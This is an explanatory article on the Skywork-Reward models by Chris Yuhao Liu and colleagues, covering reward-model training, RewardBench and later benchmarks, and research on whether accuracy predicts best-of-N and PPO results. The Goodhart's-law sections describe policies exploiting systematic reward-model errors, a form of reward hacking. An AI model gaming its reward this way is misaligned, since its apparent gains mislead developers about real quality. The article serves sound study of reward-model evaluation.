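# Chris Yuhao Liu's Skywork reward models and what reward-model benchmarks measure

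## Reward models, their scores, and Liu's first Skywork models

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good people would find the answer. Developers use reward models to improve chatbots because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can tell which of two replies they prefer. Skywork-Reward is a family of free, downloadable reward models that Chris Yuhao Liu and colleagues at the company Skywork AI began releasing in 2024. The larger of the first two models ranked first on RewardBench, then the standard public test of reward models, and a second generation followed in 2025. Researchers disagree about how much such a result shows. Some hold that test accuracy predicts how well a reward model will perform in some uses better than in others. Others take gains across many tests as evidence of a better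 model, and a third group argues that scores on public tests can rise without the model improving.

### From preferences to a number

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another language model has labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The developer takes an existing language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that has a single output, the reward. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training with human feedback, derives the training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, $e^r$, and that an answer wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Write $r_c$ for the reward of the chosen answer and $r_r$ for that of the rejected one. Then

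$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_c}$ gives the form on the right, in which only the difference between the rewards appears. Training adjusts the model's weights so that this probability becomes large across the dataset or, what comes to the same thing, so that the loss becomes small:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen preferred})$$

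Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If the chosen answer scored 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss would be 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so training on pairs the model already ranks correctly still widens the gap between their rewards, but by less as the gap grows. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability as 2 and 1, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with the reward of another answer. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early systems and stayed in use.

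A trained reward model has two main uses. In best-of-N, a developer draws N answers to the same prompt from a language model (the policy) and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. Drawing more answers raises the chance of getting an excellent one, but also the chance that a poor answer earns a high reward because of a flaw in the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, warn that simply raising N can make the results worse for this reason. Developers can also train the policy on the winning answers, which is called rejection sampling.

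Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy directly. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and a learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert writes the goal as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

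The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ and answers $y$. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty matters because the reward is only an estimate from a finite set of pairs, and a policy that has moved far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce answers unlike any in those pairs. Best-of-N requires good choices among the answers of a fixed policy, while RLHF requires rewards that stay sensible as the policy and the kinds of answers it produces keep changing.

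### How RewardBench turns rewards into a ranking

Developers used to test reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) objected that annotators disagree so often in those datasets that accuracy tops out somewhere between 60 and 70 percent. They built RewardBench, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), from 2,985 pairs of answers that people had checked. In many pairs, the rejected answer has a definite fault, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The reward model scores each answer separately, and its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, which would be about 50 percent if rewards were random.

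| Category | Pairs | Typical contrast between chosen and rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's reply against a clearly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Replies of similar quality, or a polished reply to the wrong instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful reply; for harmless prompts that merely sound alarming, a helpful reply against a refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a faulty version |

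Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally. Reasoning has 984 code pairs but only 447 mathematics pairs, so Lambert and colleagues gave the mathematics pairs more weight to make the two subjects count equally. The overall score is an average of the category scores. Because Reasoning has about four times as many pairs as Chat, one Chat pair affects the overall score about four times as much as an average Reasoning pair.

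The original paper also added a fifth group of older test sets at half weight, which the Skywork team's tables leave out. As a result, ArmoRM, the best open model in the original paper, scores 89.0 in that paper and 90.8 in the Skywork comparison, even though its results in the other four categories are identical. Overall scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat the fifth group the same way.

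Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 count as one win, and so do rewards of 1.01 and 1.00.

Comparing pairs is a fairly easy test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder format, in which the best answer must outrank every alternative, usually three of them. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page counts 1,824 items. If a reward model got each single comparison right 90 percent of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the best answer first in 0.9³, or 73 percent, of cases. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because all three use the best answer's reward. Random rewards, for example, put the best answer first 25 percent of the time, whereas three independent coin flips would give 12.5 percent. For pairs, the guessing rate is 50 percent. A model that is nearly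 perfect on pairs can still have plenty of room to improve when it must find the best of four answers, a task much closer to what best-of-N requires.

### Who Liu is

Before working on reward models, Chris Yuhao Liu studied machine unlearning, the removal of information from a model after training. Liu's CV of October 2023 names unlearning as the main research interest and lists a Ph.D. in computer science and engineering at the University of California, Santa Cruz, begun that September after two earlier degrees there. Unlearning is still the subject of Liu's thesis. The thesis prospectus, from February 2026, is titled *Enabling LLM Unlearning at Inference Time by Decomposing Detection and Intervention*, and the university's announcement lists Liu as a Ph.D. student.

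Liu is first author of both Skywork-Reward papers, which appeared in October 2024 and July 2025. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the unlearning work and the Skywork work under the same name. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give their affiliation as 2050 Research, Skywork AI, and name Liang Zeng and Yang Liu as corresponding authors. On Hugging Face, where Skywork publishes its models, Liu's profile shows membership of the Skywork organisation and activity on the pages of the 2024 reward models. The findings of the 2025 paper are the joint work of twelve people, though the first author of a machine learning paper has usually done most of the work.

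### The 2024 models

In 2024, the Skywork team focused on data, using an ordinary architecture and, in the end, an ordinary loss. The team gathered about 378,000 preference pairs from public datasets and cut them to about 80,000, selecting by task category and by the scores that ArmoRM, an existing reward model, gave to the answers. Part of the pool came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B, and some of that dataset's prompts turned out to overlap with RewardBench's.

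Adding adversarial safety examples lowered performance on general preferences by more than it improved safety, as measured on an internal validation set. The team then kept only the adversarial pairs that the previous version of the reward model already ranked correctly. Safety scores rose, and general performance barely changed. Training on correctly ranked pairs can help because their Bradley-Terry loss is still above zero. A pair with a score gap of 1, for example, has a loss of 0.31, so training keeps widening the gap. This kind of filter also discards mislabelled pairs, along with the hard pairs from which the model had most to learn.

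The team started with two chat models, Google's Gemma-2-27B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which have 27 and 8 billion parameters. It gave each model a new reward layer and trained it for two passes over the 80,000 pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 1,250 updates. For comparison, it trained the same two base models on all 378,000 pairs, and on a mix of about 700,000 pairs that another group, RLHFlow, had assembled from eight well-known datasets. The table gives the RewardBench results, with the two strongest competing models at the time at the bottom. The RewardBench maintainers had not verified the competing models' scores.

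| Model and training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, 700,000 pairs | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, 378,000 pairs | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 80,000 pairs | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
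| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| SFR-LLaMa-3.1-70B-Judge-I | 92.7 | 96.9 | 84.8 | 91.6 | 97.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 92.2 | 93.6 |

The team summed this up as quality over quantity. The results support this, though the choice of public datasets contributed more to the gain than filtering the pairs did. For the 27B model, replacing the 700,000-pair mix with the team's own unfiltered pool added 4.5 points, and cutting that pool to 80,000 pairs added another 1.2. For the 8B model, the two steps added 4.9 and 0.7 points. Filtering slightly raised both scores while keeping only about a fifth of the pool.

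The gain is also concentrated in one category. Chat Hard rose by about 20 points for both base models, which accounts for nearly five of the almost six points gained overall, while Chat fell slightly. The 27B Skywork model was behind the runner-up, SFR-LLaMa-3.1-70B-Judge-I, on Chat and Reasoning and a little ahead on Safety. It ranked first because it led by 6.6 points on Chat Hard, or about 30 of the 456 pairs. Most of those pairs come from LLMBar, a collection made largely to fool automatic judges with answers that look good but miss the instruction. A reward model needs to resist such answers, but doing so is a narrow basis for claiming that it is the best reward model in general.

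The team also tested whether a different loss would improve the 27B model, training it with eight versions and comparing them on RewardBench. Most of the alternatives are designed to widen the gap between the two rewards or to concentrate on difficult pairs. Hinge loss, which penalises only pairs whose gap is below a fixed margin, scored 93.3. Focal loss, which gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks confidently, scored 93.6. Plain Bradley-Terry scored highest at 93.8, a tenth of a point ahead of a version that divides the reward difference by a constant. A tenth of a point overall corresponds to about two Chat Hard pairs, so the order at the top means little, and the safer conclusion is that none of the alternatives helped.

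Only cross-entropy scored poorly, at 87.6. It classifies the chosen and rejected answers separately, so a good answer to one prompt must score above a bad answer to any other prompt. Bradley-Terry does not require this. Cross-entropy's Chat score dropped to 74.9, although its Safety score of 94.0 was the highest of the eight.

After releasing the models, the team kept cleaning the data. Training on a subset of 66,000 pairs raised the 27B model's score to 96.3, and adding 20,000 carefully chosen pairs raised it to 96.8. The team did not release these versions at the time because it had not yet tested them in its own RLHF training and could not tell whether the higher scores came from overfitting or from a better reward signal. The launch post for Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024) had also listed the link between a reward model's score and the quality of the policy trained with it as future work.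 By 2025, Liu and colleagues were writing that scores on the benchmark had begun to saturate, with the top models clustered near the maximum. This leaves open how far a lead of five points on RewardBench, or even one, should lead a developer to expect better answers from best-of-N or PPO.

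## The view that accuracy predicts best-of-N better than RLHF results

Testing whether a more accurate reward model leads to better answers requires a way to measure answer quality, and asking people after every training run is slow and expensive. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a reward model in place of people. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a different share of the training pairs for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard, or "golden" reward, and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 golden-proxy pairs.

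For each combination, Wen and colleagues measured how often the proxy agreed with the golden reward model about RewardBench's pairs of answers. They also used the proxy to improve a policy, by best-of-N and by PPO, and calculated how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average golden reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised with the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised with the golden reward under the same settings. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the golden reward, and 0 means it brought no improvement.

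The linear correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for a correlation of 0.75, though reward models of similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality. Best-of-N is more predictable because it only chooses among answers that the policy already gives. PPO was also at a disadvantage here because the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was set to zero.

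How much better accuracy predicts best-of-N results than PPO results depends partly on the test answers. With RewardBench's own answers, the rank correlations were 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. With answers drawn from the policy's own starting model, they were 0.64 and 0.65. The results by subject are stronger evidence of a gap. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

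Wen and colleagues explain the loss by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. In the simplest version, the proxy's reward is the golden reward plus random noise, $r = r^* + z$. Selecting high rewards then also selects lucky noise. If both parts follow a normal distribution, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$, the share of an apparent gain that is real is

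$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

With equal variances, $d$ is 0.5, so an answer that appears to be 2 points above average is actually 1 point above on average. Such a reward model would rank 75 percent of random pairs correctly. At 90 percent accuracy, $d$ would be about 0.90.

Accuracy did not determine how much of a gain was real, as it would have if the errors were only noise. With one golden model, the golden reward barely fell as best-of-N selection became stronger, while with another it fell under nearly all the proxies, including some of similar accuracy. Some errors must therefore be systematic, and optimisation can exploit these repeatedly. The ten reward models differed only in randomly swapped labels. Models from different developers probably differ more systematically, in which case accuracy would predict even less.

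### Harder tests

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) returned to human judgments in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. It also contains 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, taken from existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each of these prompts comes with 32 answers from a single model, and the team mostly dropped prompts on which nearly all or nearly none of the answers were right. The reward model therefore scores the kind of mistakes a policy makes naturally, as it would in best-of-N. On the coding prompts, many reward models picked worse answers when there were many candidates to choose from.

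The team then used nine reward models to train nine policies. Each reward model scored 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became "chosen" and one at a randomly drawn rank became "rejected". The policies learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of pairs instead of scoring new answers as the policy changes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes on the policies' answers.

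Accuracy on the human votes best predicted how people ranked the policies, with a correlation of 77 percent reported by Frick and colleagues. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ranking. The policy trained with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached an Arena score of 1216, against 1178 for the original Llama model. That difference corresponds to winning about 55 percent of votes between the two. The policies trained with the two 2024 Skywork models reached 1176 and 1173, no measurable improvement on the original.

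With only nine reward models, the usual 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics before singling out the best one. They had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and such a narrow range of scores makes any correlation with RewardBench unstable. They warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model. Their DPO set-up, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 answers by a fixed policy, is closer to best-of-N.

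*RM-Bench*, by Yantao Liu (not Chris Yuhao Liu), Yao and colleagues (2024), tests whether reward models detect small errors of content. GPT-4o wrote both the chosen and rejected answers for most prompts, so a reward model can't succeed on those prompts by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. In one example, a correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer version with the same error 4.66.

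Every answer exists in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing three chosen with three rejected versions gives nine pairs per prompt:

- **Easy:** the chosen answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the rejected answer has the more elaborate style.

Skywork's 8B model had the highest average accuracy of nearly 40 reward models, at 70.1 percent. It scored 89.0 percent on easy pairs and 74.7 percent on normal ones, but 46.6 percent on hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

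To compare these scores with PPO results, Yantao Liu and colleagues used four existing reward models and the policies trained with them. Across mathematics, coding and safety tasks, the scores had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The abstract overstates this as a strong correlation. The p-value is consistent with twelve data points, but these come from only four reward models, and the team used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code. They didn't test best-of-N in this experiment, so it can't show whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N or PPO results better.

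RewardBench 2 allows that comparison. It has 1,865 prompts by the paper's count, and about 70 percent of them are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What a right answer does |
|---|---|---|
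| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or helps, as the request warrants |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked, not a similar one |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers |

The Ties domain has its own scoring method. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct answer should outrank every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. Rewards of 3.0 for red, 2.8 for green and 1.0 for black meet both conditions. Rewards of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.5 have the right order, but the arbitrary preference for red over green is much larger than the gap between green and black. In RLHF, such rewards would push a policy towards always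 saying "red". The overall score averages the six domains equally, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

### The same scores in best-of-16 and PPO

To test best-of-N, Malik and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They had 113 reward models choose among the answers on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This is the strongest evidence that accuracy predicts best-of-N results, and it covers far more reward models than the other studies. The team deliberately chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. A developer with a strong policy may therefore see little benefit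 from a reward model with a higher score.

For PPO, the team trained the same starting policy with each of 17 of its own reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. Training it with DPO instead, on preference data that many of the reward models had used, raised the score to 60.3. The table shows five of the 17 models.

| Base model and data of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
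|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, deliberately mislabelled data | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, Tulu and Skywork data | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Skywork data only | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low benchmark score did predict a bad policy, but above that, PPO results levelled off. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about as good as the DPO version.

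These nine reward models shared the policy's lineage and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results of all 17, but PPO with them ended between 54.5 and 56.4, barely above the starting point. Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so different later training was enough to cause the drop. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not remove it.

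Two of Ai2's own reward models shared the policy's lineage but were trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. PPO with these models brought the policy to scores of 57.0 and 58.5. Their best-of-16 results were also mediocre, so the problem wasn't confined to PPO. These models are separate from the ones Liu's team released.

Excluding the three worst reward models, the published RewardBench 2 scores of the other 14 correlate at about 0.7 with best-of-16 results and about −0.7 with PPO results. The negative correlation comes from the five mismatched models. All five also scored higher on the original RewardBench than any of the nine matched models, so a developer who used either benchmark to choose a model would have chosen badly for PPO.

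Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's data and training settings to a model from the policy's own lineage, rather than use the finished reward model itself. The Skywork data is still useful for this. Adding it to the Tulu data raised the average RewardBench 2 score for every base model the team tested with and without it, and the Tulu reward models trained on both datasets did well in PPO.

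Accuracy doesn't always predict best-of-N results better than RLHF results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, has a slightly higher rank correlation with PPO results (0.37) than with best-of-N results (0.26), though both correlations are low.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for the contrast. Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between rewards, but RLHF depends on them through the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean over the answers the current policy is likely to give.

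Suppose a policy gives three answers, a, b and c, with equal probability, and a is really the best and c the worst.

| | Reward for a | Reward for b | Reward for c | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, and a higher number means a higher probability. A small training step changes that number in proportion to

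$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability and $\bar r$ the average reward. For answer a, this is ⅓ × 0.01, or 0.003, under Model 1 and ⅓ × 0.63, or 0.21, under Model 2. Model 2 therefore pushes the policy towards the best answer about 63 times as hard. Its mistake about b and c costs little, because both lose probability to a. In best-of-N, the size of the gap is irrelevant. Model 1 always picks the best answer available, while Model 2 picks wrongly whenever the draw contains b and c but not a.

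Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse of the variance's cube root. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate one gives a very good answer a much higher reward than everything else. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

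Multiplying Model 1's rewards by 50 gives 25.5, 25.0 and 24.5, which have a variance of 0.17, and the handicap almost disappears. The example could therefore show only a difference in units, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them. A difference can remain even then, because a reward model may separate good answers from terrible ones very clearly and still give nearly equal rewards to the answers that a particular policy tends to produce. A larger multiplier also weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy by the same factor, and it amplifies the noise from estimating each training step with a limited sample of answers. In preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards did not change the pattern, though the team leaves open whether a cleverer method would.

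In the main experiment, the team trained a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, with six reward models and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. One of the six ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did, but its rewards were squeezed closer together. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed model, which the team built to show that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. Variance and accuracy combined had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because the true reward can level off or fall once the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

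Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. Razin and colleagues proved this and observed it with publicly available reward models. This could explain the lineage effect, since the Llama-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers well in best-of-16 but may have given them rewards too close together for PPO to work well. Alternatively, their rankings may have become unreliable as the policy's answers changed during training. The PPO scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

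The same research group has since tried to build this dependence into the accuracy score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a wrong reward for an answer does almost no harm if the policy hardly ever gives that answer. An error can even help when a mediocre answer is more likely than the best one. Training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time, and giving it an undeservedly low reward steers the policy away from it. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do usually correlated better with RLHF results, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

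*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on three benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with RLHF results. On one of those benchmarks, a stricter score that also takes the written reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95. The models' accuracies on that benchmark were all between 73 and 76 percent, too close together to distinguish the models.

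## The view that gains across seven benchmarks show a better reward model

Liu and colleagues agree that a high RewardBench score is weak evidence of a good reward model, and they cite the experiments by Wen, Frick and their colleagues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* still relies on accuracy, but reports it on seven benchmarks with different prompts and sources of labels. A reward model can do well on one benchmark by learning its peculiarities. Seven benchmarks have fewer peculiarities in common, so a large gain on all of them is more likely to come from better predicting which answers people prefer.

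Five of the seven benchmarks are RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two halves of PPE (one uses human votes, the other checkable answers). The other two are RMB, which covers 49 kinds of real-world task and includes best-of-N questions, and JudgeBench, which pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

### Where gains on RewardBench stop

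When Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models, they found that RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90 while average scores on the newer tests barely moved. Their full results include 24 earlier open models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, of which six score below 85 on RewardBench and eleven score above 92. On average, the higher-scoring group leads the lower by 11 points on RewardBench and by 20 points on its successor, RewardBench 2, which Ai2 also built. On PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which come from other groups, the lead is only about 2 points.

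QRM-Gemma-2-27B is the most extreme case. It scores 94.4 on RewardBench and ties for the highest RewardBench 2 score among the 24 models. But its PPE scores are little better than guessing, at 52.3 on the human votes and 54.8 on the checkable answers.

Liu and colleagues suspect that developers have over-optimised for RewardBench, and they also blame a lack of new data. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 are based on the 2024 Skywork models or were trained on very similar data. Even the best open model before V2, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, was trained on Skywork's 80,000 pairs. Its developers had GPT-4o label how much better each chosen answer was than the rejected one, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

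Skywork's own 8B model also appears to have gained on one benchmark and lost on another after retraining, but the loss may be an error in a table. The new version, v0.2, rose from 92.5 to 93.1 on RewardBench and fell from 71.8 to 64.7 on RM-Bench, yet Liu and colleagues give its RM-Bench score as 72.1 in another table. The lower figure includes 70.5 percent on easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, and 74.2 percent on normal ones. This makes v0.2 the only one of 17 models to do worse on easy pairs than on normal ones. An easy score of about 93 would produce the 72.1.

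### How the team chose 26 million pairs

The V2 models use the same Bradley-Terry loss as the 2024 models, so the case for them depends on their data. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources into a collection called SynPref-40M, then tried to identify the reliable labels.

Skywork began with the 80,000 pairs of answers in its 2024 dataset. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and which qualities the user probably wanted. They also wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then decided which answer was better. They could use search engines and chatbots to check facts or code, but could not leave the decision entirely to a chatbot. The pairs that people checked became "gold" data, and those that language models labelled became "silver" data.

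The team then repeated three steps:

1. It trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. It searched the unchecked pool for pairs that resembled the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. It had several strong language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Each language model answered several times, and the team combined the answers into one verdict. New human labels went into the gold data.

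In the second step, the number of similar pairs, $k$, depends on the probability $p$ that the reward model gives to the chosen answer:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the reward model ranks wrongly brings in 8 similar pairs. A correctly ranked pair with a reward gap of 1 has a probability of 0.73 and brings in 3 similar pairs, and one with a gap of 3 brings in 1. Each new round of training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by a small margin.

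Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. At that pace, they would have labelled about 100,000 pairs, well under one percent of the final dataset. Liu and colleagues give only an upper limit of 500,000.

The team used no new human labels for the tens of millions of remaining pairs. It trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs alone and used it with the best reward model from the earlier rounds. A pair could keep its original label if the gold model agreed with it and either the other reward model or the language-model judges did too. About 5 million pairs passed this test without any new labelling. To save effort, the team sent language models only the pairs that the best reward model ranked wrongly.

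This left 26 million pairs for training and discarded 14 million. For one experimental model, the 40M variant, the team added the discarded pairs back with their "chosen" and "rejected" labels swapped.

To test the filter, people judged random samples of its decisions. They agreed with 86 percent of its decisions to keep a label and 92 percent of its decisions to swap one. When the two 2024 Skywork models did the filtering together, the figures were only 71 and 60 percent. If the sample of swapped pairs is representative, nearly 13 million of the 40 million original labels were backwards, though for ambiguous pairs this may only mean that people's preferences differ.

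### What the human labels added

Adding more public data without checking it helped little. The team trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4 across the seven benchmarks, and the one trained on the combination averaged 68.9. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes had the best score on PPE's human votes, 69.4, but scored only 58.4 on RM-Bench. Training data that suits one benchmark can lead to poor results on another, which is a good reason to use several.

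The next experiment used an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. The scores are averages over the benchmarks.

| How the team treated the data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no checking | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, rejects swapped and put back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

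Human guidance raised the final score by almost 5 points. Putting the swapped pairs back raised it by 4 points when people had guided the filter, but by only 0.3 points without that guidance.

Some of the gain in the first round came from the annotators' tools. Language-model labels alone added 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, only slightly more than language-model labels alone. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes written by language models, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and chatbots as well.

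All of these experiments measure success by benchmark scores, so they show which data raises the scores but not whether the resulting reward model leads to better answers.

### The scores, and how they compare in 2026

The table shows four of the eight V2 models below two earlier ones. It uses the RM-Bench scores from the detailed breakdown.

| Model | Average | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RMB | PPE votes | PPE checkable |
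|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 2024, Gemma 27B, v0.2 | 71.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 73.8 | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 |
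| V2, Llama 8B, 40M variant | 88.6 | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 87.2 |

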